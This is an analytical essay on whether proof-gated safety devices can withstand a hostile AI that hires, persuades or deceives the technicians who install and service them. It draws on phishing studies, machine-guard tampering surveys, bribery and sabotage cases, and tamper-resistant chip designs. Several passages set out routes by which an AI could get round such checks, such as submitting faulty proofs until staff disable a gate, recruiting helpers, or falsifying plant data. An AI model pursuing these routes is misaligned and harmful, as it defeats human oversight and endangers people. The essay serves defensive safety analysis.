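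A newer paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), reports two experiments with more than 14,000 people, in which AI systems tried to get them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. Talking to the AI raised the rate of petition signing by nearly 20 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most, so we can't infer from the 16 points in the *Science* paper that an AI is either likely or unlikely to get somebody to act.

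Unlike altering a gate, signing a petition takes a few seconds, is legal and makes many people feel good. I expect the effect on technicians to be much smaller, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

### Deceiving

Most controlled trials of AI deception involve phishing, in which a message poses as something legitimate to get the reader to click a link or hand over information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups. An AI system researched the members of one group online and wrote each of them a personal email, and 54% clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, 56% for emails written by an AI with some human help, and 12% for the generic phishing emails sent to the comparison group.

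With about 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to show whether the AI and the experts differed, but the gap between either of them and the generic emails is too large to put down to chance. The main change is that the AI did in minutes what takes an expert much longer.

Other targets have been harder. In 2025 Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters to send chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. This shows how much a success rate depends on the message and the audience. It doesn't show that older people are more careful, because the test had no comparison group and the emails weren't tailored to each person.

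AI voices can also persuade people. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI phoned 240 volunteers playing employees of an invented company. About half gave away information they were supposed to protect, though people warned beforehand did so less often. The information was also invented, so the volunteers had little reason to guard it.

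*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) reports a longer trial, the one most relevant to a technician. It studied scams in which a stranger builds a friendship before asking for something. Volunteers spent a week texting with partners they took to be human, some of whom were AI systems. At the end, 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. Only 22 people took part, so the figures could easily change in a larger trial. But an AI that can keep up a friendship for a week could presumably keep up many at once, which a human swindler would struggle to do.

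Deception could be a bigger threat to gates than open persuasion, because a deceived technician might break a rule while thinking they are carrying out an approved repair. The defence then depends less on the technician's honesty than on whether they can reliably check the instruction, such as by calling a supervisor on a known number.

### From a click to a broken safety rule

The evidence is strongest that AI systems can get people to do ordinary jobs, such as running a hose into a tank, and weakest that they can get people to help them past a device's proof gate. A contractor who runs the hose is doing ordinary work for ordinary pay and has no particular reason to ask who the client is. RentAHuman and Andon Labs show that AI systems can arrange jobs like this, though often with people helping in the background.

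A technician who disables a safety device could lose a job, go to prison or be hurt, whereas someone who clicks a bad link in an experiment loses nothing. Tampering also takes time, leaves traces and may happen in front of colleagues. At each stage the technician can stop and report the request. Rogers found Adi's ten messages off-putting even though the job was only to deliver flowers, and a technician who got ten messages about a gate would have good reason to tell someone.

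On the other hand, the experiments may understate what current systems can do. Most used models from 2024 or early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much stronger ones have come out since. Most also gave the AI a single conversation or email, while a real attacker could spend months looking for the technician with the largest debts. People sometimes recruit strangers online for sabotage, and an AI might learn to do the same.

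To test this directly, a company could install dummy gates that look exactly like its real ones but control nothing, and ask its technicians to agree in advance that it may test their security at some point in the next year. Researchers would then randomly assign the technicians to three groups. An AI would ask the first group to do something to the gate that their training clearly forbids, a skilled human tester would ask the second, and nobody would approach the third. The third group would show how many technicians bypass a gate without being asked.

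Within the first two groups, some technicians would get an offer of money, some an argument and some a false instruction, so that the results for hiring, persuading and deceiving stayed separate. Offering money would be the hardest part to run ethically because it means offering people bribes at work, and the company would have to promise not to punish anyone who accepted. That promise would have to stay secret until the test was over, because technicians who knew about it would have less to fear than they would in real life.

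The main result would be the share of technicians who altered the gate, not the share who replied or said they would. The researchers should also record how many technicians reported the request and how soon, because an early report could end a real attempt before the request reached anyone willing to carry it out.

The trial would have to be large. If the human tester succeeded with 5% of technicians and the AI with 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each of those groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If none of 300 technicians complied, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate would reassure a factory owner with two technicians, but it would be less reassuring for a device with thousands of technicians around the world, if an AI could approach hundreds of them before anyone raised the alarm.

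## How often do people disable safety checks without any AI involved?

People often disable safety checks that slow down their work. In the newest large German survey, respondents, most of them workplace safety specialists, estimated on average that people had defeated the guards on about 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. In dozens of known cases, strangers abroad have also paid people to break their employers' rules. A hostile AI could try to recruit a technician in the same way, or it could benefit from a gate that a technician had already switched off for some other reason.

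### Guards on factory machines

Protective devices on machines include fences, light barriers, and doors with interlocks, which are switches that stop the machine while the door is open. Like a proof gate, these devices block certain actions no matter what the operator wants.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied the problem for Germany's accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). According to the full German report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, 940 people connected with metalworking firms filled in a questionnaire in 2004. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other staff and managers on training courses. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated just under 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. The firms' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

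The often-repeated figure of "over a third" is an average of people's opinions. The researchers decided against a full count because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Stefan Otto (2022) still called their study the only systematic one on the subject.

In the second part of the study, inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device on a routine visit or staff pointed one out. The resulting 202 cases can't show how common the practice is, because every machine in the sample had a defeated device. The problem wasn't confined to old equipment, since 58% of the machines were built in 1995 or later. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on these machines, though the missing protection wasn't always the only cause.

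DGUV's newer survey, published in English as *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), ran online between 2020 and 2022 and covered all industries. Nearly 70% of its 839 respondents were safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers defeated the guards on 17.2% of machines for particular tasks and then restored them, and left the guards defeated on another 10%. Respondents from small firms put the combined share at 37.1%, and those from large firms put it at 23.1%. Of all respondents, 57.3% thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

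The figures of 37% and 27% don't show that the rate has fallen, because the first is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in every industry. One machine can have several devices. The newer sample may also lean towards people who had seen the problem, because DGUV recruited through safety fairs, trade magazines and social media. On the other hand, workers can hide tampering. Respondents in the 2006 study judged that workers could quickly undo it in 90% of cases, so an inspector may find a working guard that was disabled an hour earlier. The true rate could be well above or below a quarter, but a rate under 1% would be surprising.

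### Why workers do it

People who disable safety checks mostly want to get the job done faster. In the 2006 study, 43% of the answers to an open question about reasons were about time: 22% mentioned faster work, 14% pressure to perform and 7% higher output. Convenience and awkward design also came up often. The operators of the 202 machines gave similar reasons for their own cases, and many added that they needed to see what the machine was doing.

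When respondents to the newer survey were asked which tasks lead people to defeat guards, 63.3% chose finding and clearing faults, 52.1% chose setting up the machine and 51.1% chose repairs (they could choose more than one). If a part keeps jamming, for example, the operator may need to watch the machine move to find out why, but the interlock stops the machine whenever the door is open.

Roughly 30% to 40% of the machines that workers had tampered with for set-up or automatic running were designed with no safe way to do the job while the safety device was working. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article written with the accident insurers, Hofmann (2022) likewise attributes most tampering to flaws in manufacturers' design of the protection.

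Differences between types of device support this explanation. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. For light barriers and similar devices, which usually get in the way less, the figure was 14.9%. If workers defeated devices simply because they disliked safety rules, the gap would probably be smaller.

Operators also tend to think that working with a defeated device is safe. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators in the 2006 study rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. More than 80% of operators said they didn't feel unsafe. Most of the time nothing happens, which seems to confirm that the guard was unnecessary. Yet EUROGIP (2022), a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries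 a year in Germany from defeated devices, some of them fatal.

Managers often know about tampering. In the newer survey, 50.8% of respondents said that a supervisor had known about at least one case, and only 17% could rule it out. Firms where managers had tolerated tampering had a higher share of defeated machines, 33% against 22.9%. DGUV plausibly takes this as evidence of how much managers' behaviour matters, but managers at firms with more tampering also have more chances to notice and ignore it. According to 21.3% of respondents, the manufacturer's own employees had defeated a device while installing or servicing a machine.

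A proof gate would obstruct work whenever it refused a safe command, which it has to do if the AI can't find a proof in time, or if the plant has changed and nobody has updated the model. If that happens every week, the German surveys suggest that somebody will eventually switch the gate off, perhaps with a manager's knowledge. Because the AI writes the proofs, a hostile AI might lead the staff to disable the gate, without ever asking them to, by often submitting late or faulty proofs. Owners could watch for this by investigating every rise in refusals.

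An AI might also find a gate that people had disabled long before. Respondents estimated that 10% of machine guards were permanently out of use. If the same were true of gates, an AI that could use any of 20 similar devices would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one had no working gate, assuming that each gate's condition was independent of the others.

The rate for gates could be much lower. An operator who defeats a guard saves time every day and mostly risks their own hands, while a technician who disables the gate on a DNA synthesizer may gain little and puts strangers in danger. A gate that approves nearly every legitimate command within a second would also be less of a nuisance than a door that stops the machine. Nobody can measure the rate until enough gates are in ordinary use.

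### The eight zeros

Higher stakes do not always make people more careful. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. They don't mention that the US military denies this.

The claim comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered extra safeguards against unauthorized or accidental launches. Blair alleged in a 2004 essay that the Air Force had set the code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorized one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about press reports of this, and that the military replied that such a code had "never been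 used to enable" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) cited documents in response. A technical manual in force in June 1973 instructs crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering any other code. The series of manuals goes back to 1962 but first mentions unlock codes in the March 1978 edition, after the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed new panels. According to the command's own history for 1977, it needed to end the launch centres' ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code" from them. From then on, crews would receive the code only as part of a launch order.

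Blair was a party to the dispute and chose which passages to quote, but he gives page numbers, and the command's history is hard to reconcile with the denial. The evidence is strong that crews already had the code they needed before the change, which matters more for gates than whether the code was all zeros. The evidence for the full 15 years is weaker, because the page showing the zeros dates from 1973. The missiles also had a rule requiring two people to be present. According to Blair, crews routinely broke this rule by sleeping on duty, and the Air Force introduced the new panels so that it could officially let one crew member nap.

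If Blair is right, the organisation responsible for this check weakened it because it preferred a fast launch, and nobody had to bribe or deceive a crew. Blair also cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list covers many kinds of mishap, including mechanical failures, as well as some deliberate violations of safety rules.

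### Recruiting people from a distance

Machine operators and missile crews had their own reasons for getting around a check. An AI that relied on human helpers would more likely have to give them a reason, by messaging and paying them, as criminals and governments already do.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-service agents to copy customers' data. The criminals then demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. According to LexisNexis, a filing with Maine's attorney general listed 69,461 people as affected.

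The bribes were small by comparison. According to court documents cited by Brave New Coin, the criminals offered up to $2,500 a person to agents in Indore, India, who worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs. The agents must have known they weren't allowed to sell customer records, but they may not have known how the buyers planned to use them.

TaskUs said it had identified two employees whom the criminals had allegedly recruited, according to Cryptonewz's *India Arrests Former Coinbase Support Agent Over Data Breach*. In December 2025 police in Hyderabad arrested a former agent, and Coinbase's chief executive promised more arrests (The Week, 2025). The filing dates the breach to December 2024 and its discovery to May 2025, so nobody at the company seems to have known its full extent for about five months.

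North Korea has recruited helpers on a larger scale. Sanctions bar it from doing business with American firms, so its programmers take remote jobs with them under false or stolen identities. The employer posts a work laptop to an American address, where a paid host keeps it connected so the programmer appears to live there. People call a home with several of these laptops a laptop farm.

In September 2026, US investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. They had raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states the year before (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Prosecutors charged 14 people in the latest round but had arrested only two when they announced the charges (Greg Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The two allegedly helped North Koreans earn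 more than $3 million from about 70 employers.

Some hosts earned very little. In March 2026, a court in Georgia sentenced three men who had let overseas workers use their names to get jobs. Two of them made at least $3,450 and $4,500, and the third, a serving soldier, made at least $51,397, according to *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Georgia). Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in her home, charged $176,850 for her help, according to Fortune (2025).

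Hosts varied in how much they knew. Erick Prince, a host in New York, knew that the workers were abroad and using false identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. But the department also says that these schemes rely on "witting and unwitting" helpers. Greig, citing an FBI advisory, reports that recruiters usually claim to be from China or elsewhere in East Asia, or to be Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They look for Americans with money problems. A host could therefore know that he was deceiving an employer without knowing that the wages were going to North Korea's weapons programme.

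The FBI advisory also describes helpers whom the North Koreans paid to threaten people in person, including at companies that had removed their accounts. So a distant employer can pay for intimidation as well as technical help, and the people threatened may never have agreed to anything.

Russia has recruited people to do physical damage. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that the Kremlin lost many of its agents in Europe when governments expelled them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that it now relies partly on amateurs, including students it finds through the messaging app Telegram. According to RFE/RL's Russian service, recruitment for sabotage on Telegram has spread from Ukraine to the European Union. People in Germany call these recruits "low-level agents" (Euronews, *Low-level agents in Germany*, 2025).

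One recruiter can enlist a fair number of saboteurs. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* describes a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people in four EU countries in 2024. The outlet is Ukrainian and has an interest in publicising Russian sabotage, but the number it reports is modest.

It is harder to say what these recruits understood, or what share of them the police have caught. In *Disposable*, Pfahler and Weigandt (2026) ask whether they are only perpetrators or also victims. The answer probably depends on the job, since someone who agrees to burn down a warehouse knows it's a crime, but someone who agrees to deliver a package may not know they are committing one.

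### Small wrongs and large ones

These recruits dealt with strangers on a screen, so many of them would have had little way to tell whether the stranger was a person or an AI. An AI could use the same approach, and anyone who can afford to run a capable AI for long could also afford the sums involved.

But none of this evidence shows that a worker would knowingly help cause a disaster. An operator who bypasses a machine's safety guard expects no harm. The Coinbase agents sold data, and the laptop hosts lied to employers. The sabotage recruits come closest because some agreed to do physical damage, but destroying property is much less serious than releasing a dangerous virus.

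An AI might not need anybody to agree to a disaster, though. The laptop hosts show that people can knowingly do something slightly wrong without knowing about the larger wrong their recruiter is hiding. A technician might refuse to help flood a factory but accept $3,000 to leave a gate switched off over a weekend if a stranger said that a delayed order had to go out. The German surveys make this more worrying, because the request would sound ordinary in a workplace where people already disable checks to save time. It would sound much stranger at a laboratory where nobody had ever switched off a gate and everyone knew what it was for.

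Known cases also leave out the people who were never caught. Prince worked with the North Koreans from about June 2020 to August 2024, and prosecutors allege that the two men arrested in 2026 had been hosting laptops since 2019. North Korea's IT workers earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to a 2022 US government advisory. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that used at least 80 stolen identities. That network, the Georgia case, the Texas and Pennsylvania arrests and the two sentences in May 2026 add up to about $10.5 million over several years. Part of the gap comes from other prosecutions, such as Chapman's, and from programmers who worked without an American host, but there are probably also many hosts whom investigators haven't found.

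Court files also leave out most refusals, since somebody who deleted the recruiter's message, or reported it and heard nothing more, is unlikely to appear in one. The files therefore don't show how many people the North Koreans had to contact to find each host. If it was five, a technician with a gate to protect would be a fairly easy target, but if it was 5,000, an AI trying the same thing would set off many alarms before it found someone willing to help.

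## Can a gate survive the people who install and service it?

A gate can make tampering slow, expensive and conspicuous, but nobody has shown that one can withstand a skilled technician with enough time and the right tools. Supporters of gates have worked on this problem mostly for AI chips, where some of their answers are quite good. The same answers work less well for a valve on a pipe, and several of them rely on another person whom an AI could try to persuade instead of the technician.

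### A box that reacts when someone opens it

A *tamper response* is a device's automatic reaction to interference. Suppose the factory's gate sits in a sealed box, and the valve's motor responds only to commands signed with a secret key stored in the box. A fine wire mesh runs through the box's walls. If a technician cuts into the box, the mesh's electrical resistance changes, and a battery-powered circuit erases the key within milliseconds. The technician can then reach the gate's electronics but can't use them to sign a command, so the motor won't turn.

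*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on protecting AI chips, describes meshes like this, along with sensors for radiation, lasers and sudden changes in temperature. If these detect tampering, erasing the device's keys and data is enough to keep a secret, but preventing anyone from using the device afterwards requires destroying it, for example by sending a surge of voltage through its circuits. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a version for laboratories, in which the equipment destroys dangerous chemicals or biological materials when it detects an intruder.

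Tamper-evident seals and cameras are a cheaper alternative. They show an inspector that somebody has opened the box, but they don't stop whoever opened it. That may be good enough for a data centre where misuse takes months to do harm, but it is less useful for a tank that can overflow in 15 minutes.

The best enclosures are hard to break into. In April 2025 only four devices had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. According to the report, states could still probably compromise the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that "tamper-proof" means little unless one specifies the attacker. Citing a RAND report, it adds that the security features on current AI chips do not protect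 them from physical attack.

A technician has far less money than a state, but has the tools, a key to the building and a good excuse for being there. A capable AI could supply some of the expertise the technician lacks.

Tamper response is also harder in the factory, because it has to destroy something the intruder needs. An AI chip is inside the box, so it is easy to destroy. An intruder who wants to flood the factory needs water and an open pipe, which are both outside the box. Even after the gate has erased its key, the technician can still fit a motor that runs without a signature.

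Sensors also go off by mistake. If a plant has 200 gated valves and each has one false alarm every ten years, the plant will lose about 20 gates a year. A technician has to replace each one, and each replacement is another chance to install a gate badly or dishonestly. The owners may be tempted to switch the sensors off, as workers in the German surveys did with machine guards.

Somebody could also trigger the response on purpose, a risk Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. An AI that wants to stop production would need only a helper willing to damage a box, which is much easier than getting past one undetected. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the tamper sensors and the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor that handles messages, so that nobody could set them off remotely. The AI would then need a person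 on site. How much damage that person could do depends on what happens when the device stops. If it shuts the valve that fills a tank, the tank can't overfill, but if it shuts a valve on a cooling pipe, it could start a fire.

### When removing the check breaks the device

A stronger design puts the check inside the component that does the work. The first requirement in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on AI chips, is that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by very sophisticated tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable.

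In the memo's design, a second processor shares a sealed casing with the AI chip, and programs can reach the main processor only through the second one. If somebody breaks into the casing, a mechanism such as a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, destroys the chip. In one version, the charge needs power to hold it back and goes off when the power fails, to stop an intruder from simply waiting for the battery to run down. The drawback is that a flat battery ruins an expensive chip. The memo suggests keeping chips powered in transit, much as hauliers keep food refrigerated.

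The memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 and an expectation that the design would remove any need for human inspections. In the more cautious 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They also call occasional physical inspections a practical necessity, because nobody could justify trusting the hardware completely before it had been widely used. An AI could try to corrupt the inspectors too, though an owner can choose them at random and at short notice.

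Building the check into a device also shifts some of the opportunity to defeat it from the people who service the device to the people who make it. One way to disable a chip after tampering is to destroy the key to software that it needs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak that software, which would weaken the protection on every chip that relies on it. The 2024 memo leaves the security of the assembly chain out of its scope. One factory is probably easier to watch than thousands of customers' sites, but one successful attack at the factory would matter much more.

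For security, nobody should open the casing after the factory seals it, which also makes repairs harder. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a sealed box of eight has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one failure that year. The manufacturer can include spare chips, which costs money, or let technicians open the box, but then someone could use a repair visit as cover for tampering. The report recommends reducing the need for maintenance and controlling access when maintenance is still needed.

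The valve's manufacturer could copy this design by sealing the gate, motor and valve into one unit that breaks if anyone removes the gate. But the technician could still unbolt the whole unit and fit an ordinary valve. An advanced AI chip is not as easy to replace, so the flexHEG requirement protects chips much better than it would protect valves.

### The hand wheel

Many motor-driven valves have a hand wheel so that workers can move them when the power is off. Turning the wheel opens the valve without sending a command, so a gate on the controller can't prevent this, however good its proof checker and box are. To make the tank overflow, an AI would need somebody to turn the wheel, which takes no expertise.

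The owners could remove the wheel, but it may be there for a good reason. Suppose the tank supplies the factory's sprinklers, and a fire destroys the level gauge. Without a reading, the AI can't prove anything about the level, so the gate keeps the valve shut. If the tank holds 6,000 litres and the sprinklers use 600 litres a minute, they run dry after ten minutes. A worker could use the wheel to open the valve fully, which would keep the sprinklers running for twenty minutes, and the extra ten could save lives.

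One compromise is to put the wheel behind a cover that anyone can break, with an alarm that sounds when they do. If the tank holds 6,000 litres when the valve is opened, it reaches its 9,000-litre limit after about ten minutes and overflows after about thirteen. The alarm therefore works if somebody reliable can get there within ten minutes, which may not be possible at night with one guard on a large site.

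A simpler safeguard is a float valve, a mechanical device that closes the pipe when the water reaches a set height. It would work whether the motor or the wheel had opened the main valve, and it would let the tank refill during a fire because the level would be low. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, gives the principle that safety-related stopping functions should still work when the main controller is compromised. A technician could interfere with the float valve too, but would then have to interfere with two devices.

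This safeguard is possible because the tank's rule is about a height, which a float can detect, whereas no float can detect whether a piece of DNA is dangerous.

### Devices that watch one another

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect networks of devices to detect intrusion better than single devices. A gate that detected tampering would warn the others, and several sensors would measure the same thing, so if an attacker altered one, its readings would visibly differ from the rest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests having every device send a regular "all OK" signal and investigating any device that stops sending it.

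This helps with the wider valve described earlier, which a fitter installs without updating the model. The tank would gain 500 litres a minute instead of at most 300. Gauge error could explain a little of the extra water, but after just over two minutes no combination of errors could explain all of it. The tank would then hold around 7,000 litres, and a monitor could shut the valve with plenty of room left.

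The monitor would also detect water added by a hose through the hatch, since the level would rise while the valve was shut. It couldn't stop that water, so it would have to alert a person.

A network of devices adds little protection if one technician services all of them. The owners could give the gauge and the gate to different firms, but that would mean more contracts and more visitors. More devices also produce more false alarms, and each monitoring device that can stop the plant gives an attacker another means of sabotage. For chips, the report suggests having three processors from different manufacturers check the same rule and vote, with the majority deciding. One bad processor could then neither approve a forbidden action nor block a permitted one.

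### Signatures from more than one person

A technician who can't alter the gate might try to give it a new rule. The usual defence is to require a digital signature on rules, as in the self-driving car described earlier. The owners keep the signing key on a computer that never connects to a network, which makes the key very hard for an AI to steal by hacking. Somebody then carries the signed rule to the gate.

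The carrier can't change the rule without invalidating the signature, but they can fail to deliver it. For chips, the flexHEG reports propose a licence that expires after, say, three months and names the oldest version of the rules that the device may use. Without a new licence, the device stops, so nobody can keep it running on an old rule for long. But anybody who delays the licence can also shut the plant down.

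The owners can also require more than one signature. The gate stores a list of n authorised people and accepts a change only if at least k of them have signed it. If it requires two out of three, one corrupt manager can't change the limit alone, and the other two can still make an urgent change when one is on holiday. The gate can require more signatures for a new rule than for a small adjustment to a number. In an emergency at night, though, finding a second signatory could take too long.

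Two people are much harder to corrupt than one only if they decide independently. If both managers rely on the same technician's report that the new valve passes 300 litres a minute, the AI only has to deceive the technician. The US missile crews also had a two-person rule, but according to Blair they routinely broke it.

### Rules about changing the rules

All these measures take decisions away from technicians and give them to whoever writes the rules. One example is Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesizers, which he describes in a comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A biosafety board might list the sequences it considers safe, and the gate would allow the machine to make only those. The laboratory's staff would have no say, so an AI seeking a dangerous sequence would try to mislead the board. A board is harder to mislead than a lone technician because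 it has several members and time to consult other experts. But one wrong entry on its list would affect every synthesizer that used the list.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is the *provable meta-contract*, secure hardware that controls how people create and change other provable contracts. It might specify a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law. The highest-level meta-contracts might contain basic human values.

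For the tank, a meta-contract could cap the limit at 9,500 litres and require two signatures and a week's delay for any change. If an AI talked both managers into signing a limit of 12,000, the limit wouldn't change. If it talked them into 9,400, the tank still wouldn't overflow, and somebody would have a week to object.

But the gate also relies on facts about the plant. Suppose the managers sign an update stating that the valve lets through 100 litres a minute, when the true figure is 300. If the tank held 6,000 litres and had room for 4,000 more, the AI could then prove that it is safe to leave the valve open for 29 minutes, and 8,700 litres would flow in. The meta-contract can confirm that the required people signed the update, but not that the figure is correct. It could also set a minimum for the flow rate, if its writers foresaw this kind of error.

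Petrie and colleagues considered a similar idea for AI chips. The original plan for flexHEG included rules that would restrict all future rules, such as a ban on any update that made chips report on their owners. They concluded that this was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. It would need a formal language for the rules, an exact definition in that language of a vague term like "backdoor", and a bottom layer of software that had to be correct from the start because nobody could ever change it. They add that the people with power over the rules might not agree to limit that power.

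Someone also has to write the meta-contract. Its mistakes are permanent if nobody can change it afterwards, but if somebody can, an AI has a reason to try to influence that person. Tegmark and Omohundro concede part of this when they discuss regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the officials who are supposed to regulate them. They write that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

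Meta-contracts therefore seem most useful when the rule is simple and the dangerous changes are easy to describe, as with a water level. They limit the harm a misled rule-maker can do and give others time to notice. They help a biosafety board much less, because its job is to make judgements that nobody knows how to write down.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

Many of these replies assume that engineers can prove things about physical objects, including how well they resist an attacker. Two people have bet on whether anyone can prove this for a lock.

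In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber published a list of useful projects that included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the shape of the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker could learn nothing about the correct key. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, predicted that nobody would attempt the project, or that it would fail in design, fail in manufacture or produce a lock that could be picked. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Goldhaber accepted, but Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would.

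Under the terms they discussed, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that covers mechanical picking, and at least three consistent copies exist. If those conditions are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacking conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone manufactured the lock, each gives half his stake to charity. Hatfield-Dodds also wanted the design to allow at least a thousand keys and to be public before the challenge.

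Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. In early December 2026 the first deadline was still a few weeks away.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that will be evidence about how much effort people are putting into physical proofs, but only weak evidence about whether such proofs are possible. A win for Goldhaber would be more informative, because a lock is small, with few moving parts, but has to resist clever people. Even then, the proof would cover only picking. While the two men were settling the terms, a commenter joked that a robot arm taking the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket presumably wouldn't count. A factory owner worried about human helpers would mainly be worried about somebody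 handing over the key.

### Is safety a property of the whole factory?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine. He declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims, though he supports the research as part of a wider portfolio. He doubts that anyone can write an adequate world model or safety specification for a place like a biology laboratory, where the rules would have to block dangerous work without blocking legitimate research on dangerous things. He would combine formal proofs with experiments and whatever else works in practice.

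He recommends Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also praise for its systems approach. They agree that the surroundings matter, but they want to include them in the proof, which would require axioms about people that nobody has.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more modest reply. Ammann writes that the approach doesn't promise "100% safety". A monitor should compare the plant with its model and switch to a cautious backup when they differ, and people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. She thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. The behaviour of a single technician with debts doesn't average out, so on her account this kind of proof largely can't cover the human route.

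In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the plant matching its model, and a monitor can detect when it no longer does. His request for a working demonstration is better justified. Another commenter agreed that there wasn't yet a compelling one, but pointed out that the position paper was less than a year old.

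Engineers who protect valuable equipment already assume that the device's own defences aren't enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that run only authorised, signed code and protect AI models even under physical attack, but it also calls for shielded rooms and double-door entrances that stop anyone slipping in behind a colleague. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly predicts that somebody will have to keep checking for tampering after trusted chips exist, partly because physical defences are much harder to verify formally. A factory owner could likewise send a second person along whenever someone services the gate, provided that the second person knows what a legitimate repair looks like.

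## For which devices is there an ungated substitute today?

No proof-gated device is in wide use, so nearly every device that a gate might protect has an ungated substitute today. Devices differ in how easily an AI could still get an ungated version if the main makers began to fit gates. DNA synthesis, 3D printers, drones and AI chips give some idea of these differences, because they already have simpler checks or laws that may soon require them. 3D printers look hardest to cover, and advanced AI chips look easiest.

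### What makes a device a substitute

A *substitute* is an ungated device that does the same job as the gated one and that the AI can find, get hold of and use before anybody stops it. Getting hold of a device includes renting it, hacking it or paying its owner.

An ungated device may do the same job as a gated one but too slowly to replace it. Suppose the factory's tank contains 6,000 litres and overflows at 10,000. A garden hose that delivers 20 litres a minute would take 200 minutes to add the other 4,000, which is too slow if a guard walks past every hour. A fire hose that delivers 500 litres a minute would take eight minutes, so in this factory only the fire hose is a substitute for the valve.

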